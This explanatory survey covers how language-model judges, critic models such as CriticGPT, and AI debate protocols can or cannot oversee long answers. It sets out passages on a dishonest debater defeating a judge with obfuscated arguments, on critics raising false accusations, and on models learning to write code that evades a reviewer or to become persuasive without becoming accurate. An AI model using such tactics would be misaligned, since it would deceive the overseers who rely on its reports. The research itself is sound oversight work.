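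Other researchers do plant flaws, but to study different questions. In *FLAWS* (2025), five models look for errors that another model inserted into scientific papers. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) uses clinical notes with an inserted error, each matched to a correct note from the same clinical scenario. These pairs would suit a test of comparison well, but the 15 models judge each note separately. One of the measures gives credit only when a model is right about both notes in a pair, so a model can't score well on it by calling every note faulty.

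*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) is the only one of these studies to vary length systematically. It changes one sentence in a document, varies the sentence's position and the length of the surrounding text, and has models rate how similar the two versions are. All the models rated the versions as more similar when the document was longer. This is reasonable for a similarity rating, since one sentence is a smaller share of a longer text, but it would be a serious fault in a judge of correctness.

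A direct test would give the same judge sound and flawed copies of answers with 100 and 1,000 steps, alone and in pairs, with a fixed amount of effort. If the judge can make 50 checks and half of the answers are flawed, the OR model predicts that accuracy on single answers would fall from 75% at 100 steps to 52.5% at 1,000. Accuracy on pairs should not fall if the judge can find the one difference with little effort.

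## When does comparing two answers mislead the judge?

Comparing two long answers spares the judge from searching for a flaw only if the flaw shows up as a difference between them and the judge gives that difference more weight than the others. Even then, the judge learns which answer is better but may not learn whether it is good enough to use.

### The same mistake in both answers

Suppose the derivation that drops a factor of two at step 62 is compared with another derivation that makes the same mistake. Every line matches, including the final answer of 36, so a judge who looks only at differences finds nothing to check. The judge may even take the agreement as a sign that both are correct.

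Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

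A comparison can miss a mistake that both answers share, and a natural misreading of the question will often appear in both. An arithmetic slip is unlikely to appear in an independent answer, so a comparison has a good chance of exposing it. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six turned out to be grading errors. On the rest, the models had made the same choice for the same reason. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

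Two models can also be wrong in different ways, so the judge sees a conflict but has no right answer to choose. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

Comparing two answers protects the judge even less against error when both come from the same model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed GPT-4.1's answers to science questions, with 50 answers per question. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

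An obvious remedy is to get the second answer from a different kind of model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this helps. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues, using one method of reading the models' internal states, measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise that rate to 9.8%. Their correlation across families, 0.26, would give 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would give 6.3%, so a more accurate second model can reduce shared errors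 more than a less correlated one. In their data, choosing models from different families made almost no difference to the number of shared errors.

Choosing models by how differently they write works a little better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated this difference by testing how well the models' responses compress together. Groups of five dissimilar models gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

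Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. The judge asks each model, in separate questions, whether a claim and its opposite are true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. When the models answered in text, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

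The judge may also share a mistake with one of the answers, in which case it sides with the wrong answer even though the two visibly disagree. Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

A trusted reference answer can expose a shared mistake by differing from it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had models choose between a correct and an incorrect response, mostly to questions in business and finance. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its agreement with human experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had not, where 0 is again chance level. References written by experts recovered much of the loss. Deliberately wrong references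 were worse than none, cutting the judge models' overall agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.21 on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of 40 reference answers in part of MT-Bench, a widely used test set, were incorrect or had invalid reasoning.

The experts took about an hour to write and verify each new question and its reference. That is practical for testing judges, but a judge overseeing work that nobody can yet do reliably has no such reference.

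### Length, tone and order

Two answers usually differ in many ways that have nothing to do with correctness, and these differences are often easier to see than a flaw. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as judges on two kinds of pairs. The ordinary pairs, from MT-Bench, were responses models wrote under normal conditions. In the misleading pairs, from the test set LLMBar-Adversarial, one response followed the instruction and the other looked good but didn't follow it. The judge either scored each response alone, with the higher score winning, or compared the two directly.

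| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored alone | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

All four judges did worse on the misleading pairs when they compared the two answers, but better on the ordinary pairs. On the misleading pairs, the weakest judge lost 16 percentage points and the strongest only 2, so comparing may hardly mislead today's best models on pairs of this difficulty.

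Direct comparison's advantage on ordinary pairs is probably overstated. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores for those pairs, which often tie, but for the misleading pairs they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that single scores tied in 67% of pairs from a public chatbot comparison site. In a separate test on matched pairs, direct comparison achieved 61% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought, compared with 21% for single scores.

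Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that judges gave for wrong verdicts on misleading pairs. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but chose it anyway. These judges gave the flaw too little weight next to the response's appealing qualities, so directing their attention to it would not have helped.

Their remedy, PREPAIR, makes the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini from 68% to 78%, which was as good as scoring each answer alone, and left GPT-4o unchanged. But the judge now has to read each answer in full, so comparing long answers no longer saves much work.

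Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how often a change of tone reverses a verdict. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, sophisticated or flattering without changing the facts. In direct comparisons, the four judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time. When the judges scored the responses separately, the order changed only 9% of the time.

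A judge that gave everything the same score would never switch, so a low switching rate does not by itself show good judgment. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which responses had to follow three formatting rules and some broke one, two or all three. Making the faulty responses more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the responses broke only one or two rules. Scoring each response separately remained about as accurate as before. A confident answer that breaks one rule is fairly similar to a long answer with one hidden flaw, although a formatting rule is easier to check than a proof.

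Comparison also encourages judges to find a winner where there is none. When both responses followed all the rules, the judges scored them equally in 85% to 93% of cases when rating each one separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties.

Order is another irrelevant difference. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), weak models that had to choose between answers about a video relied on an answer's position instead of the video. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders. *JudgeBench* (2024) does this and counts a verdict as wrong if the judge picks a different answer when the order is reversed. Swapping corrects for position but not for length or tone, which are part of the answer and so favour the same one in either order. Tripathi and colleagues got their 35% after combining both orders.

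A reference answer can also help when the differences between two answers are misleading. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 models reference answers written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The models' accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial was 75%, up from 68% with a similar prompt that had no references.

In extreme cases, a judge may respond consistently to a real difference between answers and still be useless. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that solves school mathematics problems 21% of the time. With 32 attempts at each problem, a perfect judge would find a correct one 77% of the time, but a judge that looked only at formatting found one 21% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt.

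People's choices also depend on whether they see the options together. In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, $24 against $20. Those who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries let people compare the number of entries, which arguably led to a better choice.

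The same process can hide a defect that both options have. Psychologists including David Houston and Steven Sherman have found that people tend to cancel out the features two options share and decide based on the rest. If neither dictionary includes opera terms, a buyer who needs them may not notice while weighing entries against covers.

### Answers chosen for how they look

Researchers chose the misleading responses in LLMBar-Adversarial because they looked good, but a developer can select such answers unintentionally. If a developer generates 100 answers and submits the one with the highest score, part of that score is probably due to error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) relates this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. If all the candidates are equally good, the highest score goes to the one with the largest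 error in its favour.

By the signal detection formulas, a judge with a sensitivity of 1 picks a sound answer over a random flawed one 76% of the time. If the flawed answer is instead the best-looking of ten flawed answers, and looks as good to the judge as it did to whoever selected it, the judge is right only 32% of the time. If it is the best-looking of 100, the judge is right 8% of the time.

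This judge would still be misled if they assessed the answer without comparing it to another, because they would accept the best-looking of ten flawed answers 97.5% of the time. The judge needs evidence that wasn't used to select the answer. For example, if someone chose an answer for its fluent style, recalculating step 62 is still a fair test of it.

Even when a checker is quite accurate, many of the answers it selects can be wrong. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, fewer than 5% of those that pass are wrong, but if only 1% are correct, 83% of those that pass are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a general result of this kind and confirms it in experiments. The more attempts a model needed before an answer passed the checker, the more likely that answer was to be wrong.

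*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that asking the same judge again may make an error more likely. If a judge picks a wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of three votes will pick it 65% of the time, and the majority of nine will pick it 73% of the time. This is another form of the bias that Buvanesh and colleagues could not remove with more rounds of rating.

Training a model on its judges' approval is like repeatedly selecting the answers they prefer. Tripathi and colleagues cite research in which models trained on human feedback became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. When a judge compares such a model's answer with a plainer one, most of the visible differences may favour the wrong answer.

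### A small flaw against a large one

Two long answers may each have a different flaw. For example, one payroll program might round some payments down by a cent, while another keeps paying people who have left the company. The first is clearly better, but a judge who notices only the rounding error will choose the second.

This is quite likely if the small flaw is easier to see. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of noticing the rounding error and, independently, a 20% chance of noticing the payments to former staff. The judge then has a 48% chance of noticing only the rounding error and choosing the worse program. The judge has a 32% chance of noticing neither flaw, and tossing a coin in those cases gives the wrong choice half the time, which adds another 16%. In total, the judge chooses the worse program 64% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin from the start.

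To compare the flaws properly, the judge has to find both. If each program has 100 steps and exactly one flaw at a random step, finding both takes 101 checks on average, twice as many as finding the flaw in one program. If the judge doesn't know how many flaws there are, it has to check all 200 steps. A judge who knew that only one program was flawed could stop at the first flaw, but this judge has no such guarantee.

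*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on records of AI agents doing research, which can be long. The judge scores a verified record and four to seven altered versions that contain failures, and succeeds if the verified record gets the highest score. Judges did worse at this than when the verified record was compared with only one altered version, and the drop was largest when the failures lay in how the agent had worked. Some of the drop is expected because the verified record has to outscore more versions. If a judge had an independent 80% chance of ranking it above each altered version, it would rank above all of them only 33% of the time when there were five. Every comparison includes a verified record, so the study doesn't test the harder choice between two flawed ones.

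### Better than the other, but not good enough

Many decisions are about whether to accept a single answer, such as whether to publish a proof or release a program. Suppose two candidate programs each have a 10% chance of being safe to release, independently of each other. A judge who always picks the better one will end up with a safe program 19% of the time, so releasing the winner would be a mistake about four times out of five even though every comparison was correct.

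The standard statistical model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 points to every score changes none of the predictions, so collecting more comparisons can't show which scores are high enough to be acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) sets a reference point by adding an outside option, which people can choose if they would rather have none of the answers. An answer counts as acceptable if it scores higher than the outside option.

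A simpler method is to ask about each answer separately. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 people saw sets of three responses and marked each response as acceptable or not. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses. Picking one winner from each of the 321 sets would have missed at least 304 of the acceptable responses, and would not have shown when the winner was unacceptable. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a compromise for pairs, in which the judge can also answer that both are good or both are bad.

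Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that comparison is of limited use on open-ended tasks with only one response. One could commission a second response, but for a research project that took months, this may cost far more than checking the first.

### A checker that rejected sound answers

A judge can combine the two tasks by comparing several answers and also deciding whether each is sound. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. Small models wrote four solutions to each problem. If the solutions reached different answers, a stronger model received one solution for each answer, all in a single prompt. For each solution, it had to quote the facts the method relied on, check every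 condition the method required, and judge the solution sound or flawed. It also had to find the first step where the solutions diverged. If it judged none sound, the most common answer was used.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this structured checker with the same model reasoning freely as a judge. The judge saw the same solutions and could pick one or reject them all.

| | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH-500 | JEEBench (hardest) |
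| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved, most common answer | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Problems solved, structured checker | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Problems solved, free-form judge | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Problems solved, perfect choice | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |
| Correct solutions the structured checker passed | 86.7% | 60.8% | 25.0% |

The structured checker rarely passed a wrong solution, at most 5.2% of them on any of the three sets. But it rejected a larger share of correct solutions as the problems became harder, and on JEEBench, the hardest set, it passed only a quarter of them. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why. The solutions it rejected on JEEBench tended to be shorter than those it passed, so the cause is probably not that long solutions give a checker more to object to.

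A judge that can reject every solution is not necessarily too strict. On JEEBench problems where the solutions disagreed, the free-form judge rejected all of them 68.4% of the time, and a correct solution was available in only 6.1% of those rejections. When it picked a solution, it was right 98.1% of the time. So seeing the solutions together did not cause the structured checker's failure. It more likely failed because each solution had to pass a complete list of checks, which brings back the difficulty of judging a single answer.

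The stronger model may also have solved some of the problems itself and then looked for the solution that matched. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well it does without seeing any candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* recommends controls to separate the ability to select a solution from the ability to produce one, because a judge that succeeds by solving the problem will help little with problems it can't solve.

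The small models did worse when they checked their own solutions with the structured method than when they took the most common answer. In one problem, a girl charges $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. The model quoted this condition word for word and then approved a solution that applied the charge to every mowing.

Both checkers ran only on problems where the four solutions disagreed, which saved a lot of computation on easy problems. On JEEBench, all four solutions gave the same answer about 10% of the time, and 46.2% of those shared answers were wrong.

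## How much work is saved when someone else points to the flaw?

A critic can save a judge more work than a second answer can. In the 100-step derivation that drops a factor of two at step 62, a judge with a rival derivation by the same route needs seven comparisons and one check to find the error. If a critic says that step 62 drops a factor of two, the judge needs only the check, and nobody has to write a second derivation. One check would still be enough if the derivation had 10,000 steps. The saving is even larger when the flaw is a contradiction between two steps. A judge working alone might have to check all 4,950 pairs of steps to find it, but only one pair if a critic names it.

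Nie and colleagues found an example when they re-examined the solutions in Hard2Verify. Experts had marked every step of 42 solutions as correct, but five had flaws serious enough to invalidate them. One of the five, about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, relied on the false claim that every cut runs all the way across. A square with one rectangle filling its top half and two side by side in its bottom half is a counterexample, because the cut between the lower two stops halfway up. The experts missed this flaw when they labelled the solution step by step, but anyone can confirm it with a quick sketch.

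### One check for a million steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how little a judge needs to read when two debaters do all the searching. The question has a yes-or-no answer that depends on an input of n bits. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and they take turns adding to a transcript of any length. The judge reads individual bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each one based on those already read, and then gives a verdict. The *debate query complexity* of the question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read to ensure that the debater with the right answer can always win, whatever the other writes.

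*Cross-examination* keeps this number small. Suppose a circuit computes the answer using logic gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice argues that the output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value, he says, does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final output, he can point to that instead.
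3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, reads its value and its two inputs, and checks them against the rule for that gate. Bob wins if Alice got it wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

If the true output is 1, Alice must get at least one gate wrong to end at 0, and Bob names that gate. If the true output is 0, she writes every value correctly and no accusation can succeed.

The judge reads log₂(size) bits to learn which gate Bob named and three more to check it, for a total of log₂(size) + 3. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate. For a billion gates, it is about 33 bits. Li and colleagues treat each human judgment as a single query, so by that measure both cases take one query.

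Confirming that the computation is sound takes just as little work. Certifying that an answer has no flaw normally takes n checks, but here the judge accepts a million gates after checking one, because Bob had every reason to name a bad gate and the one he named was fine.

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads k bits per debate can read from fewer than 2^k different places across all possible debates. If each of the input's n bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least about log n bits. Letting the judge make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this limit by only three bits.

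Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can settle exactly the questions in a class called PSPACE/poly. These are roughly the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, given a hint of moderate length that depends only on the size of the input. A judge who reads an entire debate of moderate length can settle exactly the same questions. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken in assessing the whole debate, and Bob names a step that she got wrong.

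The paper's conclusion says that about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is optimistic, because 20 is the lower limit for an input of that size, and the number the paper proves sufficient grows with the size of the computation. For a trillion gates it is 43, which is still very little to read.

This theory assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption. A person does the checking, and the guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Mistakes do less damage when there is only one check to make, because false alarms can't build up.

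The theory also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They don't need it for a single circuit, since Alice only has to run the computation and Bob only has to check her work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a form of cross-examination for debaters with limited computing power. It also handles computations that involve chance. One debater states the probability that the next bit is a 1. If the other accepts this probability, the next bit is drawn. Otherwise, the other debater stops the debate and disputes it. The assumption of unlimited power matters much more when a debater knows that a conclusion is wrong but would have to do an enormous amount of work to find out why.

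### How good the critic has to be

Real critics miss some flaws, so a judge has to decide how much to trust an answer when the critic finds nothing. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, the critic finds any existing flaw with probability c, and the judge can always tell whether an accusation is true. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the answer has a flaw is (1 − c)/(2 − c).

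This is the earlier formula for a judge who works alone, with c in place of the share of steps checked. If a critic who catches 80% of flaws finds none, there is still a 17% chance that the answer has one. The judge's work no longer depends on the answer's length, but the critic's does. A critic who has time to check 80 steps catches 80% of single flaws in a 100-step answer and 8% in a 1,000-step answer.

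### Finding errors and confirming them

Nie and colleagues built a system that divides the work this way. One language model, the proposer, looks for errors. It splits a solution into two parts and each of those into two more, then examines the whole and every part separately, with the full solution available each time. Another copy of the model, the validator, takes one suspected error at a time and votes 16 times on whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the most "serious" votes that any one suspected error receives, and the system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

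They compared this with 16 votes by the same model on the whole solution. Sound solutions to research problems are rare and valuable, so they capped the share of sound solutions each method could reject and measured how many flawed ones it caught. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b with a 5% cap.

| Flawed solutions rejected | Votes on the whole solution | Propose and confirm | With a trained validator |
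| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Suppose one candidate in 100 is sound, and an expert reviews every candidate the system passes. With no filter, the expert reviews 100 candidates for each sound one. At the Putnam100 rates, that number falls to 65 with voting on whole solutions, 32 with proposing and confirming errors, and 12 with a trained validator.

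Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for the table using the same solutions they tested, which makes every method look better than it is. They also ran a fairer test on Putnam100, setting the thresholds on 100 other sound solutions. Proposing and confirming errors then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 sound ones. Voting on whole solutions rejected none, because even a unanimous vote wasn't reliable enough to meet the 5% limit.

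Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the share of flawed Putnam100 solutions caught at around 40%. When each method used about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting caught 41% of the flawed solutions, while proposing errors and then confirming them caught 86%.

Part of the improvement comes from a more thorough search, and part seems to come from giving the validator an easier question. On FirstProof-Eval, flawed solutions got more votes for rejection than sound ones in about 68% of possible pairs. When the model voted on suspected errors, the serious ones got more votes than the others in about 90% of pairs. By the signal detection formulas, the model's sensitivity rises from about 0.7 to 1.8. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people labelled the solutions, while a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the errors.

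On Hard2Verify, splitting a solution and looking for errors took about 95,000 tokens, while one vote on one suspected error would take about 6,000 by itself, or a sixteenth as much. About three-quarters of those 6,000 tokens are input, which includes the whole solution, so even confirming an error takes more tokens as solutions get longer. A person who already understands the solution could go straight to the disputed line.

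Nie and colleagues also used stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. The system found mistakes in every one, and human experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions held after revision. In a separate paper on a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 50 years, the system found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases are good evidence that a critic can find real errors in long technical work, but we don't know how many errors it missed, because nobody has a complete list.

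### Code critics

The AI researcher Jan Leike makes the same point about bugs in general that Christiano made about security problems. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base while a second model points out possible bugs for a person to confirm. OpenAI, where he then worked, had already tried this with summaries. Its *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws much more often when they saw a model's critiques.

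The company then trained a critic for code, called CriticGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered program, and the critic learned from the ratings. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

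In one example, a function was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that this is insecure, since files in a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir2, would also pass. A programmer can confirm this in seconds. But CriticGPT also complained that the program opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else.

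CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect whether somebody had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model's overall verdict can therefore miss a flaw that a model finds when it has to point to something specific.

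CriticGPT also made many false claims. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also imaginary ones. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, though still more than people working without it. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

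McAleese and colleagues also applied the critic to ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two rates cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only answers the critic had flagged.

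One experiment tested whether a critic helps people choose between two answers. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, without running either. Giving them critiques of both programs made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, but each program got only one critique. The critics mostly failed to spot the bugs, so the contractors had to compare the programs largely unaided.

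The programs were also short. The answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, about a screenful, so the study provides little evidence about how well a critic searches long work. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines either.

In December 2025, OpenAI said that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical use and described a successor that can read a whole code repository and run the code. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that it reviews every proposed code change inside the company and that 80% of reactions to it are positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and it reviewed more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

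OpenAI set this reviewer to avoid false alarms, even though it then misses more bugs, because developers start to ignore a tool that is often wrong. This is sensible for everyday use, but it makes a review that reports no flaws weaker evidence that the code is correct. If the stricter setting cut the share of flaws it reports from 80% to 50%, the chance that a flaw remains after such a review would rise from 17% to 33%. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to write code that gets past it.

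### False accusations against sound answers

A critic who gets credit for finding flaws has a reason to claim them in sound answers too. The judge has to check each claim and could make a mistake each time. If a critic lists ten imaginary flaws and the judge has an independent 5% chance of believing each one, the judge rejects a sound answer about 40% of the time. Cross-examination allows Bob only one accusation, which keeps the rate at 5%. But a critic who suspects ten places and can name only one may pick the wrong one.

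The same problem appears in Nie and colleagues' system, which rejects a solution based on the most convincing accusation against it. In the test with separately chosen thresholds, two of the 50 sound solutions each drew an accusation that the validator upheld in all 16 votes, so more votes would probably not have prevented their rejection. When the system was not allowed to reject any sound Putnam100 solutions, it could not reject any flawed ones either with the untrained gpt-oss-120b as validator. Training the validator on 1,687 labelled accusations, slightly more than half of them false or minor, raised the share of flawed solutions rejected from 0% to 85.8%.

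In debates, making debaters give up a few points to pursue an accusation can discourage false ones. Elizabeth Barnes, who tested debate protocols at OpenAI, explains one such rule in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. When each debater says the other has made a mistake, either can give up a little of their score to choose which claim the judge examines next. An honest debater does this several times on the way to the flaw and regains all the lost points by winning there. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never reaches a flaw. This only works if the honest debater knows where the flaw is.

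### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debates between people, describes how a dishonest debater can prevent the honest one from finding the flaw. Its first example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but quick tests can show that the number isn't prime.

The honest debater cites a primality test as evidence that RSA-2048 has smaller factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater then makes the same kind of objection, claiming that the proof of the test's reliability contains an error that is too hard to find.

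The judge now has two arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains a flaw but can't locate it. If the judge checks a few steps in each, all of those in the honest argument will be true, and so will almost all of those in the dishonest one. An all-powerful debater would factor the number and name the false claim, so this problem does not arise in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. The proof about the test is short enough to check in full, and an error in it should be much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number. If no one finds an error, that is good evidence that there is none.

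There is also a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two statements is wrong, because if A is true, it can't imply something false, and if A is false, the error is in asserting it. The debater then defends each statement in the same way, using new statements that are also equally likely to be true or false. This gives four statements, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and still only one is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

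The honest debater can be certain that F is false without knowing which of the 1,024 statements to attack. The judge must then search alone, which takes about 512 checks on average.

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, people who knew physics debated in front of judges who didn't, on questions such as what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. Barnes and Christiano thought that for all the physics questions they studied, a debater could build an argument for the wrong answer whose flaw could be found only by checking every claim. The debater picks claims that sound relevant and would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, but otherwise have about an even chance of being true.

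Honest arguments could look much the same. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. At the ends of its branches, the debaters never disagreed about a claim by more than about 100% versus 96% confidence. If 30 independent claims are each 96% likely to be true, there is a 71% chance that at least one is false. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

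Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had not firmly shown by experiment that this strategy works. They had written some such arguments and found them convincing, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A reader commenting on their report suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opposing argument was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, which is hard to explain to a judge who hasn't.

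Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument in advance and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write out. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. Other researchers have since designed debate protocols to deal with obfuscation.

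## When can a few checks stand in for reading everything?

Obfuscated arguments work because one false statement among a thousand can overturn the conclusion. Two newer debate protocols therefore accept only robust arguments, whose conclusions fail only if many steps are wrong. Even without an opponent, a judge can test a robust argument with a few random checks.

### Sixty-six papers out of 99

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that people will believe if a majority of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose the field has 99 papers, so the claim needs 50, and an AI system called Alice reports that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 must be bad, meaning they are incorrect or don't support the claim. A judge who checks one of the 66 at random has a 26% chance of finding a bad one, and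 ten checks raise that to 96%. The size of the field hardly matters. If Alice cites 6,600 papers out of 9,900, eleven checks give the judge the same 96% chance.

If Alice cites only 50 papers, a single bad one overturns the claim, and the judge may have to check all 50.

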